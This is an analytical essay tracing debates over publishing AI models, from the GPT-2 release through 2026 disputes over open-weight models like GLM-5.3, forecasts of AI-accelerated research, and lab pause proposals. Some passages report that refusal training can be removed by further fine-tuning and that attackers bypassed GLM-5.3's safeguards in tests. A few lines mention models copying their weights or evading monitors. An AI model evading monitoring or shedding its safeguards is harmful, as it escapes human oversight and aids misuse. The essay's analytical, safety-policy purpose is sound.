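Irene Solaiman was the first author of OpenAI's 2019 report on releasing GPT-2, and later moved to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. There Solaiman wrote *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, which turned the choice between publishing and withholding into six levels of access:

- **Fully closed:** outsiders cannot use the system and may not know it exists.
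- **Gradual or staged:** the developer releases it in steps, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.
- **Hosted:** people can type requests into a website, but can do little else.
- **Cloud or API access:** outsiders' programs can send requests, and the provider may let them adapt the model.
- **Downloadable:** people can get the weights, but perhaps not the training data.
- **Fully open:** everything is available, including the data.

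Staged release fits awkwardly on this scale because it describes how access changes over time, while the other five levels describe what an outsider can do with a system on a given day. Solaiman acknowledged that GPT-2 had since become downloadable. The scale still improved on Bostrom's 2016 list, which separated kinds of information but had no category for a model that millions of people can use without being able to copy it.

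Solaiman also found that developers of prominent language models restricted access more often after GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion weights were mostly near the open end of the scale, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. Hugh Zhang and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had feared this when they warned that OpenAI would make secrecy respectable. But large models were also becoming expensive to train and worth selling, so companies might have closed them even without OpenAI's example.

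### Documented links and resemblances

Later in 2023, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* for withholding the weights of some future models. (A foundation model, such as GPT-4, is one that people can adapt to many tasks.) Seger worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began as part of Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, were more sceptical of the dangers. The paper's 25 authors included two members of EleutherAI, the group Connor Leahy co-founded after his attempt to copy GPT-2, and one researcher at Meta, which had a stake in the debate.

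| Early work | Later work | Link |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release, 2019 | *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* | Solaiman wrote one and was first author of the other |
| Brundage and colleagues on malicious uses, 2018 | Seger and colleagues | Ben Garfinkel and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh were authors of both |
| Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model of a race | Seger and colleagues | Eoghan Stafford was an author of both |
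| Shevlane's work on GPT-2 and disclosure | Seger and colleagues | Shevlane commented on the later paper |
| The 2018 report and the GPT-2 report | Kapoor and colleagues | Citations |
| Alexander's careless developer | Seger and colleagues | Resemblance |
| Musk and Altman on concentrated power | All three later papers | Resemblance |

Most of the documented links between the open-weights debate and earlier arguments involve work on misuse from 2018 to 2020. The 2015 arguments about superintelligence resemble parts of the later debate, but a link to them is much harder to establish.

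### The careless developer becomes a malicious user

In his essay, Scott Alexander worried about a developer who would use published research to build a superhuman AI without doing the safety work. The threat in Seger and colleagues' paper is usually someone who downloads a finished model and uses it to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. This person needs much less skill, doesn't have to win a race, and intends the harm. The closest figure in the 2015 debate is Dr. Evil, whom Steven Levy asked Musk and Altman about, though Levy and the founders were imagining him with a superintelligence.

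The open-weights debate no longer relied mainly on the premise of a hard takeoff. Seger and colleagues thought that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the threshold for the most extreme risks, but that some models might soon. They considered it more speculative that a model might copy its own weights elsewhere or evade the people monitoring it. They also recommended keeping some models closed "at least initially", because society might become better at withstanding the risks. That advice assumes a fairly slow takeoff, since nobody could strengthen a hospital's computers in the month allowed in Alexander's example. Kapoor and colleagues defined the risk they assessed as intentional misuse, which excludes the control problem.

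This made the argument easier to test. An experimenter can ask volunteers to plan an attack with and without a model, whereas nobody in 2015 could test what a superhuman AI would do. The later argument also covers fewer risks. Studying whether a model helps fraudsters reveals little about whether a capable system will escape its makers' control.

The concern about careless developers did return, but it was less prominent. Seger and colleagues worried about companies that build a product on an open-weight model and never install a corrected version. A flaw in the original could then persist in thousands of products. Bostrom had similarly warned in 2016 that AIs built from one template might all fail in the same way.

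Kapoor and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion about uniformity. They thought open weights might lead to more varied systems, and so to fewer simultaneous failures, because people can alter an open-weight model more freely than a closed one. The two claims compare open weights with different alternatives. If a thousand companies would otherwise rent the same closed model, giving them weights to alter probably adds variety. If they would otherwise have trained their own models, sharing one open model reduces it. Few companies can now afford to train a leading model, which favours Kapoor and colleagues' comparison. But light adaptation may change a model's tone and leave a deep flaw in place.

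### Safeguards that users can remove

The argument about removing safeguards was largely new. GPT-2 had none to remove, because it continued whatever text a user gave it. Middlebury's researchers added an ability when they fine-tuned it on extremist writing in 2019. Developers have since trained models to refuse dangerous requests, and that training is stored in the weights. Someone with the weights can train the model a little further on examples of compliance until it stops refusing.

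Seger and colleagues concluded that developers cannot assume a model that passed its safety tests will stay safe after release, because the tests cover only the original version and the public can modify the model. They therefore wanted developers to assess what a modified model might do. Kapoor and colleagues accepted that users can undo a model's safety training, but pointed out that this can also happen to a closed model if its provider lets customers fine-tune it.

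Researchers are trying to make weights that resist such changes. *MIT Technology Review Examines Debate Over Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a summary of an October 2026 article, describes attempts to train models without any harmful material, so that an attacker has less to uncover, and to make models resistant to tampering. It adds that, according to a recent preprint, no existing method withstands every kind of attack.

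### Irreversibility as a danger and a benefit

Bostrom had noted that a laboratory that starts out open may find it hard to close, and critics of publication had long said that nobody can recall a copied file. Seger and colleagues later wrote that there is no "undo" function if a released model turns out to cause serious harm. Kapoor and colleagues listed the inability to withdraw access as one of five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones. The others are broader access, easier customisation, the ability to run the model on one's own computers, and the developer's inability to monitor its use.

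Irreversibility also has advantages for honest users, who get to keep the model too. People rarely mentioned this in 2019 and treated irreversibility mainly as a reason for caution, because they were thinking about what an attacker could keep. A scientist who publishes an experiment on a closed model may find a year later that the company has retired it, so nobody can repeat the work. Kapoor and colleagues complained that this already happened regularly. A hospital that runs downloaded weights keeps its patients' records on its own machines, and no supplier can switch the model off.

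### Who decides how models behave

Musk and Altman had wanted many people to have AI so that no company or person could rule everyone else. The concentration of power feared in the later papers is more ordinary. Solaiman wrote about a few rich companies that control the data and computers needed to build AI systems and can steer the field. Kapoor and colleagues wrote about who decides what a model may say. If most people get their information through one company's model, that company's rules on politics or sex apply to all of them, whereas anyone with the weights can set different rules.

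This version is easier to defend because it relies little on the founders' claim that many AIs would restrain one another. A small publisher can benefit from setting its own rules even if its model could never stop a rogue superintelligence. But computing power still limits who can benefit. Solaiman noted that ordinary personal computers are unlikely to run large models, so a person who downloads one may still have to rent machines from a large company.

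Seger and colleagues took concentration of control seriously but asked whether open weights were the best remedy. They identified three purposes of openness: letting outsiders evaluate models, speeding up beneficial progress, and distributing control. For each, they looked for a less risky method, such as giving auditors special access or letting the public take part in decisions about how developers build and govern AI. Bostrom had recommended partial openness for similar reasons, but he was warier of faster progress, which Seger and colleagues counted as a benefit.

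Their approach lets people favour some of the aims of openness without favouring every release. One drawback, which Brundage and colleagues had acknowledged in 2018, is that the developer, or whoever supervises it, keeps the power to decide who gets access. Seger still took the opposing case seriously in October 2026. According to the summary of MIT Technology Review's article, she said that the clearest argument for open models was to prevent a mass concentration of power.

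### Outsiders who inspect, and outsiders who defend

Bostrom had hoped that outsiders would notice safety problems that a project's own staff had convinced themselves were not there. Kapoor and colleagues made a similar argument about auditors and journalists. They cited earlier scrutiny of digital technology, in which people from the groups most affected had found harms that developers missed. But they noted that outsiders must compare a model with its training data to learn whether it absorbed a prejudice from the data or made it worse, and that most developers who release weights do not release the data.

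Seger and colleagues rejected the comparison that advocates of open models often make with Linux, the open-source operating system, where a large community finds and repairs flaws. A programmer who finds a faulty line in Linux can usually replace it, but a flaw in a model may be spread over billions of weights, which makes it hard to find and perhaps impossible to repair. Even if it is repaired, users have to adopt the new version, and malicious users have good reason to keep the flawed one. Shevlane and Dafoe had made a similar argument in 2020, that disclosing AI research helps defenders less than disclosing a software flaw does. Their argument probably influenced Seger and colleagues directly, since Shevlane commented on the later paper.

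By 2026 the argument about scrutiny had also become an argument about defence. In July, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face. *MIT Technology Review Examines Debate Over Open-Weight AI Models* reports that Hugging Face analysed the attack with an open model, because its questions about the incident set off the security filters of closed ones. Filters that block attackers' questions about malicious code can also block defenders who need to ask about the same code. The episode is good evidence that defenders need a model that will answer them, but weaker evidence that everyone needs the weights, since a closed provider could turn off its filters for customers it has checked.

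### From "others will copy it anyway" to marginal risk

OpenAI's reasoning in 2019 included two related claims: other groups would soon build a similar model, and each version of GPT-2 added little to what people already had. Kapoor and colleagues developed the second into a general method for assessing marginal risk. They compared the misuse that open models allow with what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already make possible. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the record of a meeting at Columbia University, lists the method's six steps.

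Suppose a developer wants to release a model that writes persuasive emails, and critics fear fraud. The steps would run as follows:

1. Specify the threat, for example criminals who write poor English and target pensioners.
2. Estimate the existing risk. Say such criminals already cheat 1,000 people a month.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and banks that question unusual payments.
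4. Find evidence of what the release would add. If the number of victims would rise to 1,100, the marginal risk is 100 victims a month.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition. Better filters might stop 80 of the 100 cases.
6. State the assumptions and how uncertain they are.

A critic who stops at the first step can make almost any release sound alarming, and one who reports all 1,100 victims blames the model for crimes that would have happened without it. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that most earlier studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk. This lack of evidence does not show that the risk was low.

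Marginal risk allows a comparison only with models that already exist, so it is a stricter standard than "others will copy it anyway", the excuse Shevlane and Dafoe had excluded. But small steps can add up, as with the successive versions of GPT-2. If each of ten models increases some harm by 5% over the one before, the total increase is 63%.

The choice of baseline matters even more. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reserves the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones. That rule could miss an open model that is slightly weaker than a closed one but still gives criminals a great deal of help, if the closed provider screens its customers and refuses criminal requests. The open model should be compared with what criminals can actually use. The framework does recognise that a comparison on release day is a poor guide to what people will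 make of the model afterwards, and it recommends further evaluation when specified changes occur.

People can now also measure how quickly others will copy a model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber skills. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A laboratory that withholds a model because of its cyber skills can therefore expect to delay others by a few months, which is useful only if somebody uses that time to repair software.

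### The dispute over GLM-5.3

The model's successor, GLM-5.3, brought most of these arguments together. Its developer, Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, had trained it to find software vulnerabilities by practising in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners access in August 2026 but held back the weights until after two weeks of safety evaluation. The licence lets anyone use and change the weights. An AI-governance researcher quoted by Baptista and Chen knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory "publicly justifying a delayed open release" on grounds of safety. This was a staged release in OpenAI's sense, though OpenAI's release of GPT-2 took nearly nine months.

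Z.ai also added safeguards by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring protect the service that Z.ai runs itself, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without either. The trained refusals come with the weights, but further training can remove them.

A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic warned in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete attacks on software by itself, as Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview could. In their simulated tests, attackers using simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against protected Claude models. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives the two models' totals as 50 and 56 successful exploits and reports that GLM-5.3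 made 410 attempts.

Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The company described this as a head start before malicious actors had similar models. Jeremy Howard had reasoned the same way about GPT-2, but defenders now had a definite task for that time. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and Jack Clark both helped write the 2018 report that proposed sharing dangerous results with trusted organisations first. Clark also defended the GPT-2 decision for OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic.

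Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it gains if customers and governments distrust GLM-5.3. But its judgement of the model's abilities has outside support, since the American government's testing centre, CAISI, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledged that defenders could benefit from the model.

### Huang's case for open models

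Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, became the best-known advocate of the other side. In July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot presented its Kimi K3 model, Huang said that American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use Chinese models, according to Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). Three days later he shared an open letter on X. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity", speed up innovation and "enable sovereignty".

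The letter, published by Microsoft (2026), defends models that anyone can "download, inspect, modify, and run" on their own machines. Universities and small companies could build on them without paying the highest prices for every task. The letter also warns that "relying solely on closed models is not inherently safe", because outsiders can breach or misuse those too (quoted in Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026)). Huang and his allies also argued that restrictions would concentrate power among a few closed providers (The Straits Times' *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026)). In October he told the United Kingdom not to depend on OpenAI's and Anthropic's proprietary systems for critical work, according to Ingham's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang warns UK against relying on 'opaque' AI models* (2026).

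Huang's case resembles the one Musk and Altman made in 2015, including their hope that decent people with AI would hold off bad actors, but these statements don't show that he took it from them. He also described a smaller danger. The founders feared that one AI would rule the world, whereas a British ministry that depends on a closed American model risks higher prices, hidden flaws and being cut off by its supplier.

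He also had a commercial reason to prefer many buyers. Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, explains that if a few AI companies dominate, they may design their own chips and reduce Nvidia's profits. The other side has interests too. Lawfare reports one unnamed source's claim that leading laboratories or their allies lobby the American government for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. OpenAI is hard to place in either camp. Greg Brockman, by then its president, warned in August about open-weight models with cyber skills close to those of the leading models, yet OpenAI had signed the letter, which had 235 signatories by early August.

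### Competition with China

China was a minor theme in the early debate, when Musk feared it would steal OpenAI's work. By 2026, Chinese companies were publishing their own models, and American companies were downloading them.

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their Republican chairmen compared the models with Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. They thought models would be harder to remove than network equipment, because people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports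 that the investigation focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

The companies' answers show how widely the weights had spread. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb ran altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States and used one to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and paid none of their developers. It thought replacing one of them, which was part of a larger system, might take six months.

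The chairmen's warning about dependence applies less strongly to weights than to equipment or a rented service, because China cannot take back a model that Airbnb has already downloaded. The committees also accepted that running models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. But users still depend on Chinese developers for later versions. The House Homeland Security Committee noted that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Bostrom saw the same drawback in openness that a developer can end at will.

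The committees also accused Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy the models' abilities. Brundage and colleagues had warned in 2018 that outsiders might reconstruct a closed system by studying its answers. If the accusation is right, keeping weights secret delays a well-organised competitor less than it appears to. But Dean Ball of OpenAI doubted that such copying could explain Kimi K3's performance.

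The chairmen called for a national effort to build American models that businesses can download and adapt, rather than asking American companies to close their models. A bill moving through Congress in September had a similar aim. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes it as promoting American open-source models while publicising the risks of Chinese ones. In Bostrom's account of a race, publication was dangerous because it helped competitors catch up, but in this race a country competes by publishing, since businesses everywhere build on whichever free model is best.

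The two parts of the chairmen's case are hard to reconcile. The chairmen warned that people can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, but an American open-weight model with the same capabilities would have the same weakness. Using American models would address the worries about hidden influence and future supply, but it would not reduce the risk of misuse unless the developer left out the dangerous capabilities.

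### GPT-2 as a false alarm and as a precedent

Both sides now cite GPT-2. Opponents of restrictions cite it as the model that was supposedly "too dangerous to release" and that anyone can now train for the price of a meal. OpenAI's later remark about "outsized caution" gave this reading some support. The House Homeland Security Committee used language similar to the old GPT-2 headline when it wrote that Mythos Preview had been "deemed too dangerous for general release" five months before Z.ai's model matched it.

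Advocates of caution treat GPT-2 as a precedent for releasing a model in steps. Solaiman noted in 2023 that some people still recommended the method despite the controversy, and Seger and colleagues listed it among the alternatives to immediate publication. In October 2026, many experts favoured starting with a closed model and widening access as evidence of its safety grew, according to the summary of MIT Technology Review's article.

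Both sides tend to claim more than the GPT-2 case can support. GPT-2's harmlessness is a reason to distrust the worst predictions about that model, but it provides very little evidence about a model that writes working attacks on software. It also does not refute those who defended OpenAI's decision mainly as practice. On the other hand, OpenAI completed its staged release without finding a reason to stop, so the precedent does not show that a developer would stop if it found one.

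The argument from silence has also returned. According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out in October 2026 that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to it. As with OpenAI's failure to find misuse of GPT-2, the weakness is that skilled attackers are hard to observe. The inference is somewhat stronger for GLM-5.3, since a break-in at a bank is easier to notice than a forged opinion on a website, but investigators still have to work out which model, if any, the intruders used.

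## How the early predictions have fared

By late 2026, people could check some of the claims that writers on AI risk had made between 2015 and 2019, but few of these were forecasts with dates. Scott Alexander asked what would follow if AI improved very quickly, and Bostrom analyzed the effects of openness under several conditions, so the later evidence mostly helps determine which conditions occurred.

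### The Riemann hypothesis

In Alexander's example of a hard takeoff, an AI goes from the intelligence of a cow to proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, in one month. According to Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had found a proof "working with Claude", the company's AI model. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Dozens of people ran the code, and several independent checking programs accepted the proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof came almost eleven years after Alexander's essay and more than seven years after GPT-2.

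The last stretch was much faster. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. On 10 August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove this, but had shown that at least 67.2% of these zeros lie on the line, up from 41.6%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the problem itself as "no closer to being solved". By October AI had proved a weaker version, which Quanta Magazine covered in *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The full proof came 102 days after Anthropic reported the failed attempt. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035, according to a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge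 Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Alexander's month therefore looks less absurd than it did in 2019, at least for a single problem. But Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler setting, while Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Alexander also put cows, chimpanzees and people on one scale of intelligence, as if all abilities rose together, and AI has not developed that way. People who can prove great theorems can usually fold laundry too, but a week after the proof, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicted that AI would need up to about a year to control robots well enough to do such simple jobs at roughly human speed.

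Yudkowsky still took the proof as a warning. He wrote that the methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. But a computer can check a proof completely and with little computation, while testing an idea for a better AI often means training one. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, also distinguished research with a measurable goal from research whose goal nobody can specify in advance. His example of the latter was the decision to train models to predict the next word of ordinary text when DeepMind was trying to reach intelligence through games. According to *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese account of the discussion by 张, he said nobody knows whether AI can make that kind of leap.

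### Whether the final stage will be fast

For most of the period since 2019, progress was gradual enough for people to follow. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one score, found that the best models had improved at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared. These models work through a problem in steps before answering. Other models gained 6 points a year.

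There are signs that this has changed. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models, showing how well each predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the measure, the logarithm of perplexity (lower is better), fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI tested the models on material from its own codebase, so the figures are better evidence about code than about anything else.

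The most detailed case for a fast final stage comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. They took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7 (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then used several methods to estimate when AI would become a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

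| Method | When it arrives |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in how much AI helps staff, by their own reports | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

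All the forecasters concluded that such an AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

These dates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Several depend on a short run of data about one company, and the earliest comes from a model that had just failed to predict the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues investigated why it failed but reached no strong conclusion.

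Outsiders also cannot check the estimate that influenced them most. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, much of which had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said the removals targeted information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is the difficulty Bostrom saw in openness about capabilities.

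Erdil doubts the mechanism, a "software-only singularity" that he described in a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, hosted by Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. In this scenario, computing power stays fixed while AIs find ways to use it more efficiently, which produces better AIs that do the same, until ten years of progress take perhaps six months. Erdil gave this a 10% to 20% chance of happening within three years and thought the evidence did not justify a higher estimate, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

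One reason for doubt is that AI progress depends on more than research staff. According to the forum post *My picture of the present in AI*, engineers who work 1.6 times as fast make overall AI progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only one kind of research work, researchers also need computing power for experiments and have to wait for them to finish, and some progress comes from larger training runs.

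The two sides are closer than their dates suggest, as both men acknowledged. A 20% chance of AIs that surpass every human expert before 2029 would have been an extreme view for most of the period since 2015. The fast forecasts also involve a slower takeoff than Alexander's example. In one simple model that Lifland and colleagues cite, superintelligence arrives in about a year if the software-only feedback loop works, which is a "moderate" takeoff in Bostrom's terms. That takeoff would start from systems that already do much of a laboratory's research, which are far more capable than the cow-level AI in Alexander's example. Sutskever's 2016 plan to share less as dangerous AI came closer depended on somebody noticing in time, and so far there has been more warning than in Alexander's story.

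### Ideas, data and computing power

Bostrom had left open whether ideas or computing power would limit progress, while Andrej Karpathy was confident in 2018 that scale mattered most. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, now gives ideas more of the credit, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world, each took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 quotes Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, as saying that many took far fewer (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high, which is a reason to distrust outside estimates of the computation used to train leading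 models.

"Algorithmic progress" also includes improvements in training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models on different combinations and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. A model needed 12 times less computing power to reach the same score with the newer data, and 3.7 times less with the newer recipes. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 44 times less computing power than one in 2019.

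Bostrom's low estimate of data's importance was reasonable when a data set meant labelled photographs, but a well-chosen collection of ordinary text improves a model at almost everything. Developers who release weights but keep their data secret may therefore be withholding one of the more valuable parts. But the experiments were very small. The largest used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, and what worked best at that size may not work best at the size of a leading model.

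Computing power still matters. Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers find out which ideas work by trying them. McCandlish's figure covers a single training run and leaves out the experiments that came before it. Bostrom's two cases now partly overlap, because ideas account for much of the progress but finding them takes a great many machines. His scenario in which a small group wins by discovering the last missing idea looks less likely than it did in 2016, unless the group can rent or borrow a large company's computers.

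Karpathy underestimated the importance of better methods, but his warning to Musk about helping Google holds up well. Patel and Han used only public recipes and text, so the 44-fold saving was available to anyone. While a university could use it to train a respectable small model, Google could use it on every machine it owned.

### How far behind the open models are

Bostrom expected openness to narrow the gap between developers, and the gap is small. GLM-5.2 was still some months behind the best closed models in cyber skills, but on a more general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the gap had almost disappeared by October. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than Kimi. Moonshot promised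 to release Kimi's weights by 4 November.

A score on one index doesn't measure how many months one model trails another, and a developer can tune a model for well-known tests. The comparison also covers only products that the public can use. 机器之心 reports that the Anthropic figures Kaplan published in December included unreleased models from August, September and November, and that the November model was clearly stronger than anything the company was selling. An open model that equals the best product on the market may still be several months behind the best model inside a laboratory.

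It is harder to say how much of this closeness comes from openness. The leading companies keep their best weights secret, and until November 2026 they treated even their pretraining curves as secret. If the leaders' openness were the main reason others caught up, the gap should have widened as the leaders became more secretive. Public recipes and data must have helped, as Patel and Han's results suggest, and developers of open models can also build on one another's work. Both are forms of openness, but they come mostly from outside the leading companies.

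Competitors can also learn from a closed model by using it. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, said that many open models train on Claude's answers and that all of them write like Claude as a result, according to 张. In the terms of 2015, a company that chose open products over open science still gave away some of the science. Schulman's observation is about style, however, and a model can pick up another model's phrasing without learning to solve the same problems. His observation therefore shows that copying happens but doesn't establish that it accounts for the open models' ability.

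The early writers mostly thought a careful laboratory could prevent a close race by publishing less. Publishing less probably does preserve some of a lead, but it has not given any company the years of spare time that Alexander's Dr. Good needed.

### Pausing when every rival is closed

In February 2026, Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually careful, dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It has since written about slowing down mainly as something for laboratories to do together. In September, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures for how much of its research was being done by AI, and said these would probably change "if there were coordination on pacing the frontier".

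Bostrom predicted this behaviour for a developer with a short lead, but openness can't be the main cause, because Anthropic's strongest competitors, OpenAI and Google, also keep the weights of their best models closed. Bostrom was therefore more accurate about the pressure than about its source. Another, less flattering explanation is that a company with customers and investors loses money by pausing, however long its lead.

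Theft could do the same damage as publication. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, argued in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that laboratories should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he said, China might steal a superintelligence still in development, and the laboratories could not slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Lifland and colleagues also expect China to be able to steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the weights. If they are right, a laboratory that publishes nothing but has poor security has less of a lead than it thinks.

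Faster progress also reduces the time for safety work that a given technical lead provides. If research moves twice as fast, a competitor six months behind has as much ground to make up as one that used to be a year behind. But the leader still has only six months for safety work, and some of that work, such as watching how people use a system, does not speed up with the research.

The companies have begun to discuss pausing without a large lead. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss, which OpenAI had just published, and other measurements. Each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own curve and wrote that he was eager to work on shared measures, but he thought loss had drawbacks as the basis for a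 limit. It does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay below the limit and still make its systems much more capable.

The 2013 race model led Bostrom to worry that developers would hurry if they knew a competitor's capabilities. Pachocki and Kaplan hope this knowledge will help developers hold back. Both could be right, because a published curve makes restraint easier only for companies that already want it. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk teams have, which would let competitors trust the figures without seeing the underlying secrets. As of early December, the limits were still a proposal.

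Even people who take the danger seriously disagree about when to act. Lifland and colleagues want an urgent industry-wide pause or slowdown, followed by an international agreement. Erdil thinks it is too early, although he and Kokotajlo both said that a global treaty might be necessary and that antagonising China would make one harder to reach.

### Machine-written propaganda and fraud

With GPT-2, OpenAI had the more modest worry that people would use text generators for propaganda, impersonation and spam. People have since done so, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have banned accounts that used their models for covert political campaigns and scams. The account holders were customers of closed services, so withholding those models' weights did not prevent the misuse OpenAI had worried about in 2019.

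Open weights add little to much of this work. A fraudster's message posing as a supplier looks almost the same as a real supplier's, and a company running a closed model cannot refuse to help with ordinary business letters. Open weights matter more for text that a closed model would refuse to write, such as recruitment material for a terrorist group, and for people who want to produce it in bulk without being monitored.

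Bans are a poor measure of how much misuse depends on open models. A company can see what happens on its own service but not what people do with downloaded weights on their own computers, so its records will make closed models look like the main tool. Bans are also better evidence of attempts than of effects, since a campaign can post thousands of comments that hardly anyone reads.

The prospects for detecting machine-written text have changed in a way that got little discussion in 2019. Detectors then could do worse on text generated in an unfamiliar way. If most open models now share Claude's habits, a detector built for one may work better on the others, though it will be worse at identifying which model wrote a text. But honest people also use these models to write, so even a perfect detector of machine-written text could not pick out the propaganda.
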